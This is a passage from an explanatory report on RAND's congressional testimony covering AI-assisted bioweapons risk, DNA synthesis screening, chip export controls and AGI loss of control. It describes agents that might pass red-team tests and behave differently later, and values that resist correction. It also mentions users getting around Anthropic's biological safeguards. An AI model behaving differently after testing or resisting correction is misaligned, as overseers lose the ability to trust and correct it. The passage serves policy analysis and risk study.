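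Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to a language model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that access made success less likely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

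A modest advantage at each step could multiply into a large one over a long project, but the trial offers no evidence that this happens. If three independent steps were each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be almost 2.9 times as likely to succeed. The benefit estimated by the same statistical model for the three central tasks together was only about 1.3.

The participants' experience helps explain why models can beat experts on written tests and still give beginners little help. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and beginners may not have known enough to notice the mistakes. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, and those without models grew more convinced that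 models would have helped.

The trial has a serious weakness: too few participants succeeded to measure the models' effect precisely. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the models' users to complete the central tasks. Far fewer did, which left only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The planned comparison is therefore compatible with anything from a large hindrance to a benefit of about 2.6 times. A dramatic effect is unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

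It's also unclear whether the trial makes real attacks look easier or harder than they are. The participants had a stocked laboratory, DNA fragments that someone else had chosen and made, and simplified tasks. An attacker would have to obtain everything and fit the steps together, but could work for years instead of eight weeks, study at night, and use a newer model. By late 2026 the trial's models were more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as a worst case.

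Nine of the 153 beginners completed the central tasks without a teacher, five of them without any AI. Because some beginners can already succeed without AI, models might be dangerous even if they only somewhat increased the small share who succeed, in a population much larger than 153.

### What AI companies have reported

In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI put stricter biological safeguards on new models as a precaution, because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a beginner make a weapon. Neither company claimed to have proved the danger, so their decisions don't show that the models actually provide such help.

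In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people had got around its biological safeguards, including those meant to keep out users in certain regions. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that Anthropic described these people as working scientists and did not say they meant any harm. The episode is therefore evidence about how well a company can control its users, but it provides little evidence about terrorism. OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a universal way past ChatGPT's biological safeguards, which suggests that it doesn't assume they will always work either.

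In June 2026 the heads of both companies, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, signed an open letter calling for compulsory checks on orders of synthetic DNA. They wrote of a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers which had kept bad actors from biological weapons "will meaningfully erode", according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. They were still forecasting this three years after Alstott had described models as already capable of helping. Their proposal was also a little convenient for them, since the rules would fall on companies that sell DNA. But many biologists and former White House officials also signed, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

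### Could one person cause a pandemic?

History gives little support to the idea that one person can kill many people with a biological weapon. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 biological attacks among the 209,706 terrorist attacks of the past 50 years, or about 0.017 percent (their report misprints this as 0.0001 percent). The biological attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each, with a median of zero. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, failed in its attempt to use botulinum toxin because it misunderstood the bacterium that makes the toxin.

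These numbers are reassuring about ordinary attackers, but they are a poor guide to Alstott's scenario. Most biological agents don't spread from person to person, so a failed or small attack doesn't grow into a larger one. A virus that does spread could cause a catastrophe after a single successful release, and we can learn almost nothing about such an event from an average over 36 attacks that mostly failed.

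The costs also favour the attacker. Mouton and colleagues put the marginal cost for a university laboratory to recreate a dangerous virus at as little as $100,000, and the cost of developing a complex vaccine against it at over $1 billion. But a university laboratory has trained staff and equipment that a lone beginner lacks. The FBI concluded that an experienced scientist at an Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Such an expert seems a more realistic danger than a beginner with a chatbot.

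Experts can also make better use of biological design tools, a type of AI that learns from genetic sequences and protein structures instead of ordinary text. Researchers have used these tools to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some worked in the laboratory. Pannu said such tools might one day help someone design a pathogen worse than any in nature. Most designs still have to be built and tested, and many fail. So the tools could make the worst attack much more harmful without enabling everybody to carry it out.

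By late 2026 nobody had shown that AI would let one person cause a pandemic or ruled it out for future models. The case for precautions depends mainly on how burdensome they are.

### Checking orders for DNA

Screening synthetic DNA is cheap by comparison. A person who wants to build a virus from its sequence needs the physical DNA, whether the instructions came from ChatGPT, a foreign model or a journal, so screening could also catch people whom an AI company had failed to stop.

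Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily. After scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, private developers wrote screening software for suppliers, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Many suppliers now follow a common protocol, comparing each order with a database of sequences from pathogens and toxins. If something matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to fill the order. Writing from a supplier's point of view in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack says that screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win business from those that screen.

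Alstott asked Congress to end this choice with two requirements. The first was know-your-customer checks by everyone who sells gene synthesis, including cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, and makers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The second was screening of genetic material above a threshold length, and he suggested 50 base pairs. He also wanted the government to support a universal, secure and continually updated screening system, which he thought would reduce suppliers' costs.

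The length threshold matters because suppliers can't recognise dangerous sequences in orders they don't examine. Lowering it catches more dangerous orders but also produces more false alarms, which somebody has to investigate. A harmless 50-letter order will almost never match a dangerous sequence by chance, because there are about 10^30 possible sequences of that length. But harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives, and a short fragment gives a supplier less information to tell them apart.

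No federal rule has yet applied these requirements to every supplier.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alstott's proposal, September 2023 | All suppliers and makers of devices | Not enacted |
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.4, October 2023 | Federal agencies, and through them the buyers they fund | Revoked January 2025 |
| Federal screening framework, April 2024 | Federally funded buyers | Replaced |
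| Executive Order 14292, May 2025 | Federal agencies | In force |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Nobody directly; proposed a rule for funded institutions | A statement of policy |
| Research policy, July 2026 | Federally funded research | In force, but not a rule on DNA orders |
| National screening policy, November 2026 | Federally funded buyers | Taking effect in stages until October 2027 |
| Senate bill S. 3741, January 2026 | All gene synthesis suppliers | Not enacted |

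### From Biden's framework to Trump's policy

In section 4.4 of his 2023 order, Biden told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to write a framework for screening. Agencies that fund biological research would then require their grant holders to buy only from suppliers that followed it. He also asked the Department of Homeland Security to assess whether AI could help people make biological and other weapons. The section is separate from the order's lower computing threshold for biological models. Biden's approach was narrower than Alstott's, probably because a president can attach conditions to federal money much more easily than he can regulate private sales between companies.

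OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* came out on April 29, 2024. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, the conditions on buyers were to take effect on April 26, 2025. A supplier declared its own compliance each year and promised to tell funded customers within 72 hours if it stopped complying. It could screen orders in segments of 200 nucleotides until October 13, 2026, when the length would fall to 50, the figure Alstott had suggested.

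The framework outlived Biden's order, but on May 5, 2025, nine days after the framework's start date, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on biological research. He told agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office. The replacement was due that August. Pannu pointed out at the December 2025 hearing that the order also called for legislation to make screening compulsory across the country, not just for grant holders, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*.

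The administration missed the deadline but continued to endorse the idea. In its nonbinding AI Action Plan of July 2025, it warned that AI could open new ways for malicious people to make pathogens. It proposed that every institution with federal research money use suppliers that screen properly, with enforcement instead of reliance on suppliers' own declarations. Ten members of Congress, five from each party, wrote to the White House asking for mandatory standards, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group.

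The delay meant that suppliers had to prepare for rules that might disappear. The 2024 framework's next stage was due on October 13, 2026, and would have required them to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble anything on a list. AI complicates this part of screening the most, because a design tool can change a sequence a good deal while keeping its function, and software that looks only for resemblance may miss it. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) observed in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still hadn't issued the promised guidance.

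Another policy under the May 2025 order, published in July 2026, ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more harmful. The policy applies if scientists use a computer to design such an agent and plan to make it. Purely computational work may continue unless it involves an entity of concern, such as a hostile country. For AI, the administration promised little more than a group of officials to monitor developments. The policy governs what funded scientists may do but doesn't regulate whom DNA suppliers may serve.

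### The policy of November 2026

The White House replaced the framework on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must now buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers, with full effect from October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists what a supplier must do to qualify: check its customers, screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that NIST has verified, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years.

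Analysts at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, thought the new policy was much stronger than the old framework. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers by trying to get past their screening. Previously, suppliers vouched for their own screening. A funded institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years.

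The administration went further on benchtop machines than the customer checks Alstott had requested. New machines will have to block any job that verified software hasn't approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. This matters because a laboratory with its own synthesizer doesn't have to place an order with anyone. However, machines already in use can carry on as before. The policy encourages manufacturers to take them back or exchange them but doesn't require it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins complained about this to *Science*, and *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reported her comments in Chinese.

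Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy in the same article, but said even the 50-letter threshold leaves a gap, because someone could split an order among several suppliers. One supplier can't see what another has sold. Closing that gap would require suppliers to share information about suspicious customers and orders, which the Action Plan had suggested. Reports to the FBI under the new policy may help, but only with orders that somebody has already flagged.

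If the aim is to stop the attacker Alstott described, the policy's biggest weakness is that it applies only to federally funded buyers. None of the groups in RAND's scenarios, including the doomsday cult, would have been likely to hold a federal research grant. A private customer can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. The White House says it wants the policy to work in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but it included no way to make that happen.

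Private orders may still benefit somewhat, much as Matheny hoped that federal purchasing would raise standards for all AI systems. But a supplier with only private customers can ignore the policy, so the market could split, with careful companies serving grant-funded customers and careless ones serving everyone else.

The policy also depends on NIST, which must build a lot in less than a year. The agency's duties are subject to available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford, who called compulsory verification real progress, doubted that the money was certain. A later president can revise the policy.

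Only Congress can give the requirement a firmer basis and extend it to everyone. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced S. 3741 on January 29, 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis suppliers to screen their orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and require screening software to handle AI-designed sequences. Neither bill had become law by mid-November, and both will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them first.

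Large American DNA companies support a law that covers the whole market. They already pay for screening, so they would gain from making their competitors do the same. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) lists the problems Congress has to solve, including the risk that companies will shape the rules in their own favour. She also argues that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. Suppliers that never sell to the United States could still ignore the rules.

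## What did RAND advise on AI chips and China?

On most AI questions RAND's witnesses asked the government for new policies, but it already had one on chips. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the machines for making advanced chips. Six months later, Matheny defended those restrictions before the Armed Services subcommittee and asked the government to extend them. He also proposed something new, which was to make some chips that could be slowed down remotely and, eventually, chips that would stop anyone from training a large model without safeguards.

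### Why chips are a good place to apply pressure

At the April hearing, Senator Manchin asked whether data mattered more to AI than the algorithm. Matheny's answer, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), compared AI to a stool with data, algorithms and computing power as its legs and talent as the floor. Governments have trouble restricting most of these, because a spy can email an algorithm or a dataset and a researcher can take a job abroad. Chips are easier to restrict because they can't be emailed.

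Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones in California, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits with machines from ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced kind. American and Japanese firms supply other essential tools. American export rules also cover goods made abroad with American technology, so TSMC needs American permission to make a restricted chip for a Chinese customer.

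Matheny asked for controls on the machines that make chips as well as on the chips themselves. A country that can't buy chips will try to make them, and once it has a factory it can keep producing them. McGuire (2025), of the Council on Foreign Relations, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the machines were the "single most decisive leverage point" the United States had in its technological competition with China.

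When Senator Peters asked where the government should invest, Matheny listed export controls third, after foreign talent and better security at AI laboratories. His fourth item was research that companies would neglect, including how to "break other countries' models". He suggested slowing foreign progress by methods such as data poisoning, which means corrupting the material a model learns from. This is much more aggressive than refusing to sell chips. He didn't discuss retaliation or the chance that poisoned data on the public internet would also end up in American models.

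### A chip with a throttle

In his April statement, Matheny combined strong controls on leading chips with licences for "benign uses of chips that can be remotely throttled if need be". The throttle would let the government be more generous to ordinary customers. A Chinese hospital, for example, could buy good chips to analyse scans, and the chips could be slowed down if they turned up in a weapons laboratory. Matheny didn't say who would control the throttle or how they would detect misuse, though he said that harmful and harmless AI projects look much alike from outside.

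In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND published a working paper, separate from RAND's testimony, on chips with built-in limits that might qualify for an exemption from export controls. In one design, a chip runs at full speed only while it has a valid licence, a code that the manufacturer signs with a secret key. Each licence covers a certain amount of computing, and the manufacturer can refuse to issue another when it runs out. In a second design, chips exchange data at full speed only with a small group of preset neighbours. A hospital could run its scanning model on such a group, but a laboratory couldn't join thousands of the chips into a cluster for training a frontier model.

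Nvidia had already sold China a cruder version. The H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed, which kept it within the 2022 rules. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software to work around the slow connections and trained the model behind R1 on H800s. Engineers can design around a permanent limit, and the seller can't tighten it after the sale. The seller could tighten a remote throttle later, but engineers might still be able to design around it.

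A throttle is also unproven against a government that can examine the chip in a laboratory. If each chip has its own key, extracting one key would disable the throttle on only that chip, but a flaw in the software that all the chips share could disable it on every one.

Nvidia has struggled to enforce limits on its chips before. In 2021 it sold a graphics card that was supposed to run at half speed when it detected cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit, and by May 2022 outsiders had found a way to bypass it completely on later cards. A state intelligence service would have far more money and patience than people who only wanted to mine cryptocurrency.

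### Chips that would refuse a job

Matheny's most ambitious idea, one of his "moon shots", was a research programme on controls inside AI chips that would prevent the development of large models without security safeguards. Such controls would be hard to design because very little information about the model is available on any one chip. In a training run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 chips, each chip does about 10^22 operations, nearly all multiplications and additions. These operations look much the same whether the model is learning poetry or virology, and they don't show whether the developer has added safeguards.

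A more realistic option is a chip that checks for a permit before joining a large cluster. A regulator would sign the permit after inspecting the developer. This would build Matheny's licensing regime into the hardware, so a developer couldn't simply ignore it. The regulator would still have to decide which projects were safe, which was the hardest part of licensing. The permits also wouldn't affect the millions of ordinary chips that companies already own.

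Matheny didn't limit this control to exports, so it would affect Americans as much as foreigners. In 2023 he called it a moon shot, and that was still a fair description in late 2026.

In March, Matheny suggested that the government treat AI hardware as critical infrastructure, a label it gives to power grids and water systems, among other things. This required no new hardware. The label mostly brings owners advice, warnings and closer contact with federal agencies. It might help a data centre notice tampering with its equipment, but it wouldn't by itself require anyone to record where chips go. The tracking he also proposed would have done more to prevent theft and smuggling.

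### Back doors and buyers' trust

Nvidia objects that remote controls weaken security. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that a built-in way to disable a chip would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. He cited the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while keeping its own way to listen in. A researcher found a serious flaw in the chip the next year, and hardly anyone wanted to buy it.

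This is a strong objection to Matheny's throttle. Anyone who stole the signing key, or persuaded the manufacturer to misuse it, might be able to slow hospitals and banks around the world at once. The throttle would add another target for attackers, though defenders can rightly reply that companies already trust Nvidia to send software updates, which could do comparable damage in the wrong hands.

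Buyers may also distrust a chip that a foreign government can track or control. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any back doors. Losing Chinese customers matters little if the aim is to keep the best chips out of China, but distrust would do more harm in India, Europe or the Gulf, where Washington wants people to buy American chips.

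Tracking a chip is much less intrusive than throttling it, because a hacker who breaks into a tracking system learns where chips are but can't turn them off. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, uses tracking. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill could rely on data centre inspections, companies' own declarations, or signals from the chips.

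In the signal method, a computer in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a message from Singapore and the chip's reply take five thousandths of a second in total, the chip must be within 750 kilometres. For a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, they would take at least thirty. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key and putting it in another machine.

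In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America noted that they put nothing in writing. But on November 30 Nvidia announced that computing companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its tracking software. This is good evidence that tracking is possible with cooperative customers, but weaker evidence that it would work on smugglers, who have a strong incentive to disable the software.

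### Three years of changing rules

The October 2022 controls covered a chip only if it exceeded two limits. The first was a limit of 4,800 on calculation speed, adjusted for how many bits each number uses. The H100 scores about 16,000. The second limit was on the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China because it exceeded only the first limit.

In October 2023 the department removed the connection test, which brought the H800 under the controls, and added limits for smaller chips. It also required licences for sales to many other countries, to make it harder for buyers there to pass chips on to China. Matheny had asked for strong controls six months earlier, but the H800 was itself an obvious reason for the department to act.

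Biden's officials went much further in January 2025, days before he left office. Their "diffusion" rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other adversaries remained barred. Most other countries would each be limited to around 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027, although companies with strong security could get more. The rule also controlled exports of unpublished model weights from training runs above 10^26 operations, making it one of the few policies to directly address the theft and transfer of models.

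Nvidia and several foreign governments objected. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Officials said the rule would burden American firms and offend countries in the middle group. The ban on selling the best chips to China remained.

### The H200 decision

That ban loosened in December 2025, when Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, and it scores more than three times the 2022 limit. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such sales with a review of each application. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: sales couldn't reduce the supply for American customers, shipments to China and Macau couldn't exceed half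 of those to the domestic market, buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent U.S. laboratory had to test the chips.

The chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* instead mentions a 15 percent share of Nvidia's revenue, which the company agreed to pay in an August 2025 deal over the weaker H20.

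The policy followed half of Matheny's advice. It used licences and customer checks, but the chips had no throttle that would let the United States limit them after delivery. The policy also depended on what counts as "leading-edge", the term in his statement. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best when Trump approved it and two behind by late 2026, yet it was more powerful than any chip the 2022 rules had allowed.

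Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House committee in January that selling Nvidia H200 chips to China would "supercharge" its military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, answered that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". He meant that Chinese developers who use American chips will write software for them and find it harder to switch to a Chinese supplier.

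Reported volumes of H200 chips for China are hard to reconcile. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the three months to October 25, 2026. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, and that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. At $30,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would cost $18 billion, over seven times the quarter's sales. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales, or perhaps the Reuters figure is too high.

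If the figure is right, the 600,000 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed could together do 10^26 operations in about five days, although connecting them all into one cluster would be hard.

On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China. She gave no reason. The day before, Washington had issued a rule that kept advanced chips out of foreign data centres serving Chinese customers remotely, but it hadn't banned the H200. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that China had largely refused deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

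### Do the controls work?

The best evidence for the controls comes from Chinese developers' own statements. In testimony to the House select committee on China, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, quoted DeepSeek's founder as saying that "our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips". DeepSeek also said it needed twice as much computing power as foreign competitors to get the same results.

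Alperovitch took the quotation from *The Rise of DeepSeek*, a January 2025 commentary by RAND's Lennart Heim. Heim argued that it was too early to call the controls a failure, because DeepSeek had used chips that were legal until October 2023. This was a RAND commentary, not testimony. There seems to be no RAND testimony to Congress devoted to chips in 2024 or 2025, though RAND's witnesses appear so often that such testimony could be easy to miss.

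Heim's argument is persuasive about DeepSeek's first successes, but it becomes a weaker defense of the controls each year. By late 2026, three years after the October 2023 rules, the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Zhipu and Moonshot were still behind the leading American developers but made the strongest openly published models. So the controls have not stopped China from building very capable AI. It is harder to say whether China would be further ahead without them, since nobody can observe what it would have built with unlimited Nvidia chips.

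In written testimony published by his institute, FDD (2026), Pottinger called China's shortage of advanced chips "the central bottleneck" that kept it from overtaking the United States. He rejected the argument that China was catching up so fast in chipmaking that America might as well sell it chips. China's AI companies clearly wanted American chips, though, and a country about to make its own in large numbers would gain little from buying them.

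Critics say the controls made China catch up faster. Charles Wessner, an innovation scholar, told Congress that the controls may speed up the development of foreign substitutes and that Chinese firms had made substantial progress in equipment and materials. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei the money and customers it needs to improve.

The H200 episode partly tests this. When the United States offered good chips, China restricted imports to protect its own suppliers, so relaxing the controls didn't stop China from replacing American chips with its own. But after three years of controls, China knew that the United States could cut off its supply, and it may not have believed the offer would last. China also announced its goal of making its own advanced chips in 2015, seven years before the controls, so they can't have started the effort,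 though they may have made it more urgent and better funded.

Smuggling is a more practical problem. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that in November 2026 investigators were examining whether companies had illegally rerouted chips to China, and that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms. A year earlier, witnesses at a House hearing blamed weak allied controls and too few staff at the department's export bureau, according to *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (Medill on the Hill, 2025).

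Export controls can still work even if some chips are smuggled. Smuggled chips cost more, arrive irregularly and come without the manufacturer's support, which makes a large cluster harder to build. Renting chips abroad is a bigger gap in the controls, because a Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia without moving any of them. Tracking the chips' location doesn't help with renting, because the chips stay where their owner says they are.

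The last major objection to export controls is their cost to American companies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in *Decoupling Risks* (2025) that the controls reduce chipmakers' revenue, research spending and employment, and that Washington should keep them to a minimum. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a podcaster in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

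Nvidia has so far borne this cost easily. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reported that China's licensed purchases made up about 2 percent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter to October 2026, and that Nvidia's profit had more than doubled in a year. The investment bank Jefferies expected the November rule on foreign data centres to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in 2027. Kress replied that total revenue wouldn't fall because other customers were waiting for the same chips. That depends on chips remaining scarce; if demand weakens, Nvidia won't be able to replace lost Chinese orders. The companies that make chipmaking machines have no such waiting customers, and one of them, ASML, expected China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026.

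### Congress takes over

Commerce made almost all of these changes by rule, so each administration could undo the last one's work. Congress has tried to make the policy more permanent, mainly through the annual defence bill.

| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American customers first claim on advanced chips | Dropped from the defence bill in 2025 |
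| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or stock monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | In the agreed defence bill, not yet law |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales to China of chips in the class of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months | In the agreed defence bill, not yet law |
| Match Act | Press allies to limit sales of chipmaking machines, and impose American limits if they don't | In the agreed defence bill, not yet law |
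| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to renting chips remotely | Passed by the House in January 2026, not among the bills added to the defence bill |

The Senate included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority for AI chips, in its 2025 defence bill. Microsoft supported the act, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Opponents argued that American buyers faced no real shortage and that stricter controls could drive friendly countries to Chinese suppliers, according to Mondaq. Nvidia, with help from the White House, kept the act out of the final bill.

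It was in a weaker position a year later. A House committee had approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In August conservative groups urged House leaders to pass the three newer bills, although Semafor reported that the White House opposed them.

*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports, citing people who spoke to Eastland, that the last committee chairman whose consent the sponsors needed agreed on December 3 to include the bills in the final defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it.

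The AI Overwatch Act also restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres, which covers some of what the Remote Access Security Act was meant to do. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions on remote use. But the reported ban covers only Blackwell and later chips, so the administration could apparently still license the H200.

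The Chip Security Act is the bill in the package closest to Matheny's ideas about hardware, but it would only let officials find out where a chip had gone. Even that was uncertain, so an amendment from Huizenga (2026), the bill's Republican sponsor in the House, directed the Commerce Department to first assess which mechanisms could reliably detect a diverted chip.

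## What did RAND say about AGI and loss of control?

RAND's witnesses mostly warned Congress about spies who might steal models, criminals who might misuse them, and rivals who might buy chips. In 2023 they said little about the risk that AI systems might cause harm no one intended. That changed in March 2025, when Jim Mitre told a Senate subcommittee that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become an independent actor.

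### Three phrases from 2023

In March 2023 Matheny said that the AI systems the government buys should not "misbehave". In June he asked for research on designing agents, AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions, to "persistently follow a set of values in all situations". In September Alstott included "progressively more general intelligence" in his list of threats.

The March and September phrases commit the speakers to very little. A system can misbehave simply by being unreliable, and buyers of any machine would ask for the same assurance. Alstott's phrase describes a trend in what AI can do, but a very general AI could still follow its instructions exactly.

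The June phrase, which describes one of the research "moonshots" that Matheny proposed, goes further because it includes the words "in all situations." That goal is difficult because developers can train and test an agent in only some of the situations it will meet. An agent might pass every red-team test and behave differently later.

Persistent values can also be dangerous. If the developers choose the wrong values, or training instils slightly different ones, an agent that keeps its values in all situations will keep them even when someone tries to correct it. A safe agent's values would need to include a willingness to accept correction. Matheny didn't mention this in his one-line proposal, but it is close to the problem Mitre raised two years later.

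In his June statement, Matheny was still mainly concerned with people misusing AI. His longest recommendation, which covers reporting, customer checks and security, begins with the aim of preventing "intentional or accidental misuse".

### A million programmers

Mitre's three-page written statement opens with a scenario set within the next few years. An AI company announces that its next model can supply, "at the touch of a button", the work of a million programmers as good as the top 1 percent of the profession. Mitre asks what the US government would do.

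Estimates of the number of professional programmers worldwide range from about 30 million to almost 50 million, so the top 1 percent are perhaps 300,000 to 500,000 people, working for thousands of employers in many countries. The company in the scenario would have two or three times as many, all working on whatever it chose. "The touch of a button" is a slight exaggeration, since every copy of the model needs chips to run on.

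Mitre thought this could disrupt the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace, but he didn't say which side would gain. The same programmers could find flaws for an attacker to exploit or for a software company to repair. Repairs help only after owners install them, and many hospitals and factories are slow to do so, so attackers might benefit first, even if defenders benefited more in the end.

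Mitre offered the scenario as a possibility. In his written statement, he called the pace of progress towards AGI "uncertain and hotly debated" and gave no probability or date. He argued that planning was warranted because AGI is plausible and its consequences would be profound. Apart from his own RAND paper, he cited only a magazine article on the AI boom, a book on military innovation, and another witness's testimony.

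### The five problems

The first problem Mitre described was the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon". He gave the example of an AI so good at breaking into an enemy's networks that it could deliver a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace. Cold War nuclear strategists called a first strike "splendid" if it destroyed the enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be used. Mitre said that such an advantage could upset military balances, spread dangerous capabilities and speed up the race for more.

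The nuclear comparison also shows a weakness in the example. A country that lost its cyber forces would still have its missiles and submarines. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the strike on the real target, because a defender who noticed would close the gaps. A cautious government would want a lot of confidence in its AI before relying on such a weapon, although a government that expected to lose anyway might take the chance.

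The second problem, a broad shift in national power, would come more slowly. Mitre drew on the political scientist Michael Horowitz for the view that adopting a new technology well matters more than inventing it. Britain pioneered aircraft carriers, for example, but Japan and the United States used them to greater effect in the Pacific in the Second World War. Mitre thought AGI could shift the balance in long-running military contests, such as the one between hiding and finding, though he didn't predict which side would win. An AI that spotted mobile missile launchers in satellite photographs would help the finders, and one that designed convincing decoys would help the hiders.

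These two problems call for different policies. If a single breakthrough is decisive, the United States should concentrate on achieving it first and keeping it secret. If adoption is decisive, the Pentagon should spend its money on networks, training and faster purchasing, and a few months' lead in the laboratory matters much less. The Pentagon can do some of both, but it has to decide which gets priority for money and the best people.

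Third, Mitre warned that AGI could become a "malicious mentor" that talks nonexperts through making dangerous weapons, such as malware. He conceded that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but added that AI agents might do some of the work. That is more plausible for malware than for a biological virus, because an agent that writes software can also run it, while the beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial still had to handle the materials themselves.

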